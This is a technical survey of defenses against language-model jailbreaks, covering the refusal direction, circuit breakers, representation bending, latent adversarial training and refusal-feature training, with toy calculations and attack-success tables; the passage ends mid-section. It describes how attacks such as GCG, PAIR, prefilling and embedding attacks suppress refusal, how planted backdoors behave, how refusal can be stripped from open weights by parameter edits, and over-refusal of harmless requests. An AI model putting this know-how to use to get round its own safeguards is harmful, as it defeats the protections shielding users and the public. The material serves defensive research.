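# Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaks: Steering at Runtime or Changing the Weights

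## What a jailbreak does inside a model, and the two places to intervene

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and a chat assistant is such a model trained further to follow instructions. Developers also train assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Others hide the request in computer code or a cipher, or append a string of gibberish found by a search algorithm. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list 34 attack methods published since 2023 and note that work on defenses lags far behind.

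Many defenses filter the incoming prompt or the outgoing answer. Two other kinds act on the numbers a model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. One changes those numbers while the model runs, and the other trains the model further so that it computes different numbers. Researchers disagree about which works better, and some doubt that the two differ much.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

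A model reads text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3-8B, a model that many of the experiments below use). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives; each adds its output to the running total:

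h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l, called an activation, a(l) is the attention output, and m(l) is the MLP output. Every layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. One pass from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and the model runs one for each token it writes.

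Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which determine a(l) and m(l) for any given input. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the activations are recomputed for every prompt. Because each layer adds to a running sum, a signal from layer 10 is still available to layer 25 unless something cancels it. A vector that an engineer adds from outside becomes part of the same sum.

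### The refusal direction

The claim that refusal has an identifiable place in these vectors rests mainly on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer. For each layer and token position they averaged the two groups and subtracted:

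r = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

This is a difference in means. Topic, length and grammar vary in both groups and roughly cancel, which leaves whatever consistently separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. For each model, they kept the candidate vector that best controlled refusal on a further set of prompts. That vector gives the refusal direction, which some papers call the refusal feature.

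Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and two harmful prompts give (3, 6) and (5, 4) while two harmless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score along this direction is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the unit vector. The harmful prompts score 3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.6 and 6.2, and the harmless ones score 1.6 and 1.2. Suppose a jailbreak wrapped around the first harmful request moves its activation from (3, 6) to (1, 2). The score drops from 6.6 to 2.2, near the harmless range, although the user still wants the same thing.

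A direction can separate two groups of prompts without affecting what the model does, so Arditi and colleagues tested for an effect by intervening on the direction. They used 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, which refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests without intervention. Erasing the direction from every layer and token sharply reduced those refusals. Adding it at a single layer caused refusals of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something like "harm" or "danger".

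### How attacks move it

The same paper examined only one adversarial suffix, a gibberish string that jailbreaks one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of equal length. The random suffix left the refusal direction strongly active, while the adversarial one reduced its activation to about the level seen with harmless prompts. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix.

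*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B) and four superficially different attacks. GCG searches for a suffix using the model's gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of handwritten templates.

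Yu and colleagues started with 400 harmful requests and, for each attack, kept those on which it succeeded. They computed the average shift in activation from the plain request to the attacked version, then measured the cosine similarity between that shift and the reversed refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the toy example, the shift is (−2, −4), and its cosine similarity with (−3, −4) is 0.98. Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly always score close to 0. All four attacks scored well above a random baseline in every model and in all but the earliest layers.

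That alignment could still have been a by-product of something else, so they tried to undo it. They reran the successful jailbreak prompts and reset the component along the refusal direction to its average value on plain harmful requests. In the toy example that average is 6.4, so the edit moves (1, 2) to (3.52, 5.36), leaving the part of the vector at right angles to the direction unchanged. The edit effectively disabled all four attacks and barely changed general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-8B went from 65.9 to 65.5.

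This is good evidence that the suppression helps cause these jailbreaks. It is weaker evidence that the reset would work as a defense, because the reset pushes every prompt to the level of a harmful one. Yu and colleagues checked its side effects on general benchmarks, not on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also complicates the picture by separating a harmfulness direction, read at the last token of the request, from a refusal direction, read at the tokens after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a persona prompt called DAN lowers refusal but leaves harmfulness high, PAIR lowers harmfulness but leaves refusal high, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, lowers both. Successful PAIR attacks that leave refusal active are hard to reconcile with a single shared mechanism. Part of the conflict may come from measurement, because Yu and colleagues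 took their readings at the last token of the user's turn, and their "refusal feature" may blend the two signals. Chua and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal returns while the model writes its answer, too late to stop it.

Role-play shows a similar split. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless twin on the same topic and in the same form. When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the contrast between the twins in the later layers kept 75 to 80 percent of its usual strength at the request but only 9 to 14 percent at the point where the answer starts. Adding the lost contrast back restored refusal, every time in the best settings, but the edit was tested on the same requests used to build it. Narrower edits, which reversed only the effect of the fictional scenario, raised refusals of the harmless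 twins by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

More than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any one of them produced almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Jailbreaks also often suppress refusal directions only partially. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured reductions of 10 to 58 percent in a Llama-3-8B model with several trained refusal directions. The single direction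 is best treated as a convenient but rough way to describe and control refusal.

### Two places to intervene

If a jailbreak works by shifting h, a defender can correct h itself or change the weights that produce it. Runtime steering corrects h with extra code that edits the activations during the forward pass, for instance by adding a multiple of the refusal direction. The weights don't change, so turning the code off restores the original model. In a weight-based defense, developers train the model until it produces a different h without any runtime edit, and every copy of the trained model includes the change. Circuit breakers are a weight-based defense that pushes the internal states of harmful answers away from where they were. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu and colleagues built on their analysis, is another. It trains a model to refuse while the training code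 removes its refusal direction.

### How researchers score a defense

The main metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The requests come from collections such as HarmBench and AdvBench. An attack rewrites them, and an automatic judge, usually another language model, checks whether each answer provides what the original request asked for.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the choice of judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judges on the same human-labeled answers. In one set of 330 answers, none of them an outright refusal, human labelers marked 73 (22 percent) as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with the labels on 85.5 percent of the set, but only 64.7 percent of the answers it marked as jailbreaks were also labeled as jailbreaks. Those figures imply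 that it flagged about 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, for an ASR of 26 percent.

Which jailbreaks work on a model also depends partly on the random seed used in its original training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 75 small base models, two copies of each. Copies of one base model broke on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984). For base models that differed only in their original random seed, the correlation was 0.811. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27 percent of these different-seed pairs. The models had a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, but the result is a reason to distrust an ASR from one model and a few attacks, and to compare rival defenses on the same starting model.

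A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR has to be reported alongside over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft, along with 200 unsafe counterparts. Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions. Newer models do much better, and Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) judged XSTest too simple for them. Their benchmark, *OR-Bench*, has 80,000 prompts that a language model produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused. Refusal rates on that subset are high by design. Rates on WildChat, a large log of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, are closer to what an ordinary user would meet.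 Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones.

Capability benchmarks test whether a defense has damaged the model's general abilities. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. IFEval uses instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count. MT-Bench consists of open-ended questions over two turns, and a judge model grades the answers from 1 to 10. MT-Bench scores are not always comparable across papers. Yu and colleagues, for example, replaced the usual GPT-4 judge with an open model.

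### Four levels of attacker access

How well a defense holds also depends on what the attacker can access. The most limited attacker can only send prompts and read answers, like any customer of a hosted chatbot. That is enough to rephrase a request, use role-play or ciphers, spread the request over several turns, and try again after each refusal. This attacker is still a threat. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them cipher-based, and most came from experienced testers who attacked deployed safeguards. Chua and colleagues design their defense for this attacker only.

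An attacker has more power if they can also write the start of the model's answer. Some services have let customers do this, and anyone who runs a model on their own machine can. Since a model continues whatever text it has, a reply that opens by agreeing tends to keep agreeing. Xu and colleagues exclude both this and retraining from their tests because they want to measure weaknesses in the model's own behavior.

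An attacker with read access to a model's internals can see its parameters, activations and gradients but cannot change the model that answers. Gradients make the search for a working prompt far more efficient, and GCG uses them for this purpose. An attacker who knows the defense can also search for prompts that get past it. Attackers without this access sometimes optimize prompts on a similar public model and hope they also work on the target.

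At the last level, the attacker has the weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. The attacker can then run the model without the steering code, retrain it on harmful examples, or edit its parameters directly. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model by editing its parameters, using less than five dollars of computing and no harmful answers as training data.

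## The case for the weights: rerouting harmful representations

A safety-trained model can still write a harmful answer if a jailbreak gets it past the refusal. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces representation rerouting (RR), a training method meant to remove that ability. Later papers on this kind of defense regularly use RR as a baseline.

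### Why the target is the answer

The argument starts with a criticism of adversarial training, in which developers train a model to refuse attack prompts. New attacks keep appearing, and a model trained against one kind often fails against others. Zou and colleagues cite R2D2, a Mistral model trained against GCG, which resists GCG well but does badly against several attacks not used in its training.

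Zou and colleagues argue that harmful answers are a smaller target than the attacks that elicit them. Whether the attacker uses a persona, a cipher or a gibberish suffix, a model that writes instructions for a bomb has to compute activations that carry those instructions. In their view, these activations don't depend on the attack. If training prevents the model from reaching them, the defender only has to decide which outputs to prohibit and doesn't have to predict attacks. Long answers also give the defense more chances to work, because a page of instructions takes hundreds of forward passes and the defense can interrupt the model at any of them.

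Later work supports the premise in part. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) traced how information flows through a model already trained to forget harmful knowledge. In the middle layers, successful jailbreaks used parameters that this training had barely changed, but toward the final layers their paths converged with those of plain harmful requests. Chua and colleagues examined activations as the model wrote and found that answers elicited by DAN and PAIR clustered with ordinary harmful answers, while those from CodeAttack were in a separate region with weaker harmfulness and refusal signals. A defense trained on ordinary harmful prose may therefore miss some of what a code-style attack produces.

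### Representation rerouting, step by step

RR needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains short harmful requests and answers in many categories. Zou and colleagues generated these with an uncensored model, then removed any that overlapped too closely with HarmBench, their test set. The retain set contains text on which the model should stay as it is: ordinary conversations, the XSTest questions and, for Llama-3, extra examples of refusals.

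Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a training example that opens with one tends to put the model in a refusing state. The training would then disrupt the refusal and leave the harmful state unchanged. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples containing only the harmful answer. These produce activations like those of a model whose refusal an attacker has already bypassed. In their tests on six attacks, this addition cut the average ASR from 5.8 to 2.5 percent. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6 percent, but hurt the model's general ability.

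Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen. The other gets a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds to each large weight matrix the product of two thin ones. Only the adapter changes during training, and it covers every linear layer from 0 to 20. The same text goes through both copies, and the training code compares their activations at layers 10 and 20:

- On harmful text: L_s = ReLU(cos(h_original, h_adapted))
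- On retain text: L_r = ‖h_original − h_adapted‖, the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance
- In total: L = c_s · L_s + c_r · L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the first loss falls only until the new activation is at right angles to the old one. The coefficients depend on the current step t and the total number of steps T. At the start, training focuses almost entirely on breaking the harmful states. By the last step, the two coefficients are equal, at half of α. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, with α at 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

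Suppose activations have two dimensions. On a harmful answer, the original model gives (3, 4), and at step 75 the adapted copy gives (5, 0). The cosine similarity is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6, so L_s is 0.6. On a harmless answer, the original gives (1, 2) and the copy gives (1.3, 2.4), a distance of 0.5. With α at 10, c_s is 10 × (1 − 75/300) = 7.5 and c_r is 10 × 75/300 = 2.5. The total is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. Most of the total comes from the harmful text, so the next update mainly turns the copy's harmful activation further away from the original's.

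By step 150 the copy might give (8, −6) for the harmful answer. Its dot product with (3, 4) is 3 × 8 + 4 × (−6) = 0, so L_s is zero. If the harmless activation has meanwhile moved back to within 0.1 of the original, the total is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, all of it from the retain loss. The vector (8, −6) is also twice as long as (3, 4), but this doesn't affect L_s because cosine similarity ignores length. In real models, Zou and colleagues found that activations often grew dramatically once the defense took effect.

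This loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and a typical reply under attack starts to comply and then breaks down into meaningless text. Zou and colleagues left it to future work to aim the harmful states at something meaningful, such as the refusal direction or the token that ends an answer. They also suggest that a provider could detect the break in the activations, stop the reply and show a refusal message.

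When the retrained Llama-3 was forced to begin its answer with the opening of a drug recipe, its activations diverged from the original model's from layer 10 upward before it had written a word of its own. When the drug's name was split by hyphens, Mistral began writing before it broke down.

### The 2024 results

The main experiment tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on HarmBench requests under ten conditions, the plain request and nine attacks. The attacks included GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. TAP-T reuses prompts from another automated search, and the multilingual attack translates the request into six languages. The remaining three assume deeper access to the model. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The input embedding attack optimizes the vectors that enter the first layer, which need not match real words. The RepE attack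 is itself a form of steering, and adds a direction at ten middle layers to make the model comply.

RR cut the average ASR from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral and from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama-3. The table gives ASR in percent, with two capability scores at the bottom.

| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR | R2D2 | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
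| Handwritten | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Multilingual | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Input embedding | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
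| RepE | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |
| Open LLM | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

R2D2 defended better than RR against GCG, the attack R2D2 was trained on, and against the multilingual attack, but its MT-Bench score fell far more. RR hardly changed the Open LLM score, an average over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On Mistral, the fluent rewrites produced by PAIR and TAP-T were the most successful attacks against RR.

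Some test conditions favored the defense. Zou and colleagues used ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set to help choose their training settings, so the attacks were absent from the training data but not entirely new to the developers. Their prefilling attack used generic openings, and they note that openings written for each request can work better. All the conversations had a single turn. XSTest was in the retain set, so it could not serve as an independent check on over-refusal. They instead used 500 harmless WildChat requests, on which refusals rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama-3.

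Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines RR with other methods of controlling activations. It gave a harmful answer under only one of the ten conditions and scored higher than the original model on both capability measures. These results don't show how much of the gain came from RR rather than the other methods.

Zou and colleagues also tested RR outside plain chat. They altered pictures pixel by pixel to make a model that reads images comply with 133 harmful prompts. It complied with 91.0 percent before RR and 14.3 percent after. A safety instruction in the prompt did not help against the same attack, and the model complied with 96.2 percent. They also wrote 100 harmful tasks for agents, which are models that act by calling software functions. One task was to send a fake lottery email. Llama-3 made the harmful call in 58 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when they forced its answer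 to start with the function's name. RR lowered these rates to 8 and 14 percent, and the model's score on a benchmark of ordinary function calls rose slightly.

### What the ablations show

The right-angle target was one of several that Zou and colleagues tried. RMU, an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge, pushes harmful activations toward one fixed random vector. On Llama-3, this training failed to converge, as did a version that drew a new random vector, centered on zero, at every step. Random vectors with only positive entries worked, but left an average ASR of 9.7 percent over six attacks, compared with 2.5 percent for RR. On Mistral, RMU converged and protected better than RR, with an ASR of 2.8 percent against 7.0 percent, but its MT-Bench score was lower, at 7.1 against 7.5. The right-angle target is useful because it is stable and preserves the model's abilities, though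 it doesn't always protect best.

Another ablation limits the claim that RR works against anything. Zou and colleagues sorted the training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong within the training category and weaker on categories far from it. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, generalized better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The differences were smaller on Mistral. Developers using RR on Llama-3 therefore can't count on it to cover kinds of harm they leave out of the circuit breaker set.

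The recipe doesn't carry over unchanged to newer models either. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used RR as a baseline on Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models, and trained for 500 steps because early experiments showed that 150 were too few. *SAFEPATH* (2025) applied RR to reasoning models with all the original settings. If those models also need longer training, SAFEPATH's baseline understates what RR can do.

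### Representation Bending

In RR, the loss on harmful text reaches zero at a right angle. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, removed that stopping point. Their method, RepBend, borrows the subtraction that produces steering vectors and turns it into a training loss. For each text they subtract the original model's activation from the adapted model's, which gives a vector v_s on safe text and v_u on unsafe text. Refusals of harmful requests count as safe text. The loss has four terms:

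L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β · cos(A_u) + γ · KL

The first term keeps safe activations near their old positions, as in RR. The second, with its minus sign, rewards the model for moving unsafe activations as far as possible from theirs. The third rewards similarity among the new activations for harmful requests (the set A_u), so that the model learns one consistent refusal. The last uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities drift from the original's on safe text. Yousefpour and colleagues found the method worked best on layers 20 and above.

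The second term has no lower bound. In the toy example, moving the harmful activation from (3, 4) to (8, −6) gives a v_u of length 11.2, and moving it to (80, −60) gives 100.1. RR's loss is zero in both cases, while RepBend's keeps falling as the vector grows. Developers must balance this term against the others and stop training in time. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be sensitive to its coefficients and may sometimes produce gibberish.

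Across eight jailbreak benchmarks, RepBend cut the average attack success rate from 60.6 to 3.25 percent on Mistral-7B and from 34.0 to 3.13 percent on Llama-3-8B. The circuit breaker models released by Zou and colleagues averaged 11.7 and 8.0 percent, respectively. RepBend's advantage was clearest against attacks that used the model's internals. Against attacks that only send prompts, NPO, which trains on the model's outputs alone, did better than RepBend on both models (1.2 against 3.5 percent on Mistral). But attacks on the input embeddings succeeded against NPO 22 percent of the time on Mistral and 52 percent on Llama-3.

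### The triplet defense, and a warning about scores

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, showed mathematically that the RR and RepBend losses are simplified cases of a more general contrastive loss, which trains a model to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Neither method explicitly separates the new harmful activations from the new harmless ones, and RR also does nothing to bring the harmful ones together.

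Their replacement is a triplet loss, so called because it compares three points. For a harmful text it is

ReLU(d(new, center) − d(new, old) + m)

where d is a distance, "new" and "old" are the activations in the adapted and original models, and "center" is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. Suppose the new activation lies 2 units from the center and 6 from its old position, with a margin m of 5. The loss is 2 − 6 + 5 = 1. Once the second distance exceeds the first by 5, the loss is zero and the pull stops, so the activations have no incentive to run off to infinity. A matching loss keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from the harmful center.

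In a second version, Simko and colleagues also inserted a small attack module at a random layer and trained it to draw out harmful answers. About 30 percent of the harmful activations in training came from a model under attack. Training Llama-3-8B this way took up to 12 hours on one GPU.

Researchers tested the defenses on Llama-3-8B with attacks on the input embeddings, using six settings that differed in learning rate, starting text and stopping point. Under one setting, 20 percent of attacks succeeded against RepBend and 2 percent against circuit breakers. Under another, 2 percent succeeded against RepBend and 12 percent against circuit breakers. A paper that reported only one setting could therefore have ranked either defense first.

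The choice of judge matters as much. Averaged over the six settings, the HarmBench judge gave RepBend a lower ASR than circuit breakers, 24.5 percent against 38.7. StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful an answer is on a scale, put circuit breakers slightly ahead, at 6.9 percent against 8.5. Simko and colleagues explain that the HarmBench judge tends to decide from the first words of an answer, even when the rest is nonsense. RR often produces such answers, so its ASR depends heavily on whether the judge counts them as successes.

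When an attacker could keep the best of the six attempts, attacks succeeded on 90 percent of requests against circuit breakers, 73 percent against RepBend and 66 percent against the triplet defense, according to the HarmBench judge. The StrongREJECT figures were 29, 39 and 12 percent. Adding the attack module to the triplet defense improved its StrongREJECT figure to 5 percent but worsened its HarmBench figure to 76 percent. Without the module, the triplet defense did better than its predecessors under both judges, though by HarmBench's stricter count none of these models withstood a determined attack on its embeddings.

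Simko and colleagues also found that the released RepBend model scored 49 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while the original Llama-3 and the circuit-breaker model both scored 75 percent. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported an average loss of only about one point across eight benchmarks, including GSM8K. These results are hard to reconcile, which is a reason to test any such model on the tasks it will be used for.

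### Successors in 2026

Several newer defenses redirect harmful representations toward a specific target. Chua and colleagues train a LoRA adapter so that the harmfulness and refusal directions activate together, both at the end of the prompt and during the first 32 tokens of the answer. If an attack hides the harm in the prompt, the harmfulness signal that returns as the model writes its answer should then trigger a refusal. Training shifts these directions, so the code recomputes them during training. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

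In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) defend against attackers who tune a prompt on a public model and then send it to a different one. They argue that such prompts transfer because models arrange harmful requests in similar patterns. One term in their loss pushes the defended model's pattern away from that of a frozen second model, while other terms pull harmful requests toward the refusal direction and hold harmless text in place. Across five models, at most 1.1 percent of transferred attacks succeeded. But when they removed the first term in an ablation on Mistral, the success rate of transferred attacks stayed at zero and the model refused far more harmless prompts. The other terms can evidently block these attacks on their own, and the first term mostly keeps the model from refusing too many harmless prompts.

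They also retrained circuit breakers as a baseline. This baseline stopped every transferred attack on Llama-3 but garbled 77 percent of the model's answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The model's MT-Bench score fell by only 0.18, so that benchmark gave little sign of the damage.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and that thinking can contain harmful material even when the final reply is a refusal. In *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) first used a contrastive loss to sort the hidden states of reasoning traces into safe, unsafe and "rethink" regions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward traces that end near the safe region, answers that a judge finds safe, and agreement between the two. If the hidden state implies a 20 percent chance that the output is safe and the judge gives the answer 90 percent, the agreement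 reward is 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3. They report that, on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the safety of the reasoning improved by an average of 82.1 percent over the base models and the safety of the final answer by 89.6 percent.

Some recent work on agents keeps the name "circuit breaker" but doesn't retrain the model. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) addresses malicious instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools. Its detector reads the hidden states at the point where that output enters and halts the agent before it commits to a harmful action. This is a runtime defense because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

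## The case for the weights: training against disturbed activations

Another family of weight-based defenses trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when its activations are disturbed. During training, extra code disturbs the activations much as a jailbreak would. Developers remove this code when training ends, so the finished model runs without any edits to its activations. These defenses specify the output but not how the model represents it, whereas representation rerouting changes the internal states of harmful answers without specifying what the model writes instead.

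Developers could also train on real jailbreak prompts, as R2D2 does by running GCG inside the training loop. But because text consists of separate tokens, GCG has to try thousands of replacements to build one attack. Activations are continuous numbers, so developers can use the gradient to find directly which small change would do the most damage. As with representation rerouting, they also don't have to predict attacks, because a disturbance has no wording.

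### The min-max objective

These methods are variations on one formula:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of −log P(refusal | x, h + δ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a harmful request, h the model's activations, δ the disturbance and θ the weights. The bracketed expression is a loss that is large when the model is unlikely to refuse. The inner step looks for the disturbance that makes refusal least likely. The outer step changes the weights so that the model refuses even under that disturbance. Training alternates between the two because each change to the weights can create a new weakness.

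The limit ε keeps the disturbed activation near the original, so that it still represents the same request. If the inner step always found the worst disturbance within that limit, a model that refused under it would also refuse under all the others. Real searches take a few gradient steps and find a bad disturbance but perhaps not the worst, so the trained model may still comply under others within the limit.

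### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner search a specific goal. Earlier versions of latent adversarial training (LAT) only pushed the model away from the desired answer. Theirs also pushes it toward a particular harmful one, so each training example needs a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The search and the training use mirrored losses:

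- Search, over δ: −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))
- Training, over θ: −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer)) + a loss on ordinary conversations

Suppose under some disturbance the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the harmful answer 0.8. The training loss on that request is 2.30 + 1.61 = 3.91. If an update brings the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.36 + 0.11 = 0.47.

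The search uses projected gradient descent. Each step moves δ slightly in the direction that most lowers the search loss and, if δ is then longer than ε, shrinks it back to length ε. In the toy example, a harmful request had the activation (3, 6) and scored 6.6 along the refusal direction. If the steps produce δ = (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2, and ε is 1.5, the projection shrinks δ to (−0.9, −1.2). The disturbed activation is then (2.1, 4.8), which scores 5.1.

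Sheshadri and colleagues disturb the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the disturbance at each layer. They disturb only the prompt's tokens because the search for disturbances and the training use different answers. The loss on ordinary conversations, which they compute without disturbances, keeps the model from refusing everything.

On Llama-3-8B, prefilling attacks succeeded 48.8 percent of the time against the original model, 13.5 percent after plain refusal training and 6.8 percent after LAT. For GCG the figures were 19.7, 3.9 and 0.9 percent. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9 to 14.3 percent after plain refusal training but fell to 3.3 percent after LAT. With LAT, the MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3. The LAT model had also trained against disturbances of the input embeddings, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not train a Llama-3 model on those alone,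 so the gain can be attributed only to the combination. The trained model did much worse against prefilling and GCG when the search for disturbances pushed only away from the refusal and not also toward a harmful target.

The same method removed planted backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that switch a model to harmful behavior. The developers did not need to know the trigger. For one of five backdoored models, the reward model's score for answers to prompts containing the trigger rose from −6.95 before training to −1.27 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.78 with the same training plus LAT. This is good evidence that training on activations can protect a model against inputs that no one thought of.

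Sheshadri and colleagues also found LAT hard to set up because the dataset, the layers and the size of the disturbance all affected the result. They worked only with models below 10 billion parameters, and they still jailbroke their best Llama-3 model by posing as a student with a history question.

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesized that LAT removes the mechanisms behind harmful behavior, and said their results support this but do not confirm it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that after LAT, two components accounted for about 74 percent of the variance in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, a larger share than in the original model. An attacker who can edit activations may therefore still need to target only a few components.

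### Replacing the search with one direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) skips the inner search for the worst disturbance. Yu and colleagues had found that four attacks all push activations against the refusal direction, so they use removing that direction as the disturbance. To check that this is close to the worst case, they took requests the model refused and compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the most damaging. But a random vector in thousands of dimensions almost always misses whatever controls refusal, so the test shows only that the refusal direction does far more damage than a random one, and a gradient search might still find something worse.

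Training goes as follows:

1. Every 4 steps, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts through the current model and recompute the refusal direction at each layer as a difference in means.
2. For each batch, flip a fair coin. On heads, remove the direction from the activations of the harmful requests, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers. On tails, leave them alone.
3. Train the model to give a refusal to the harmful requests and a helpful answer to the harmless ones, whose activations stay undisturbed.

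The loss on a harmful request is therefore an even mix of two terms:

−0.5 · log P(refusal | x, h − r) − 0.5 · log P(refusal | x, h)

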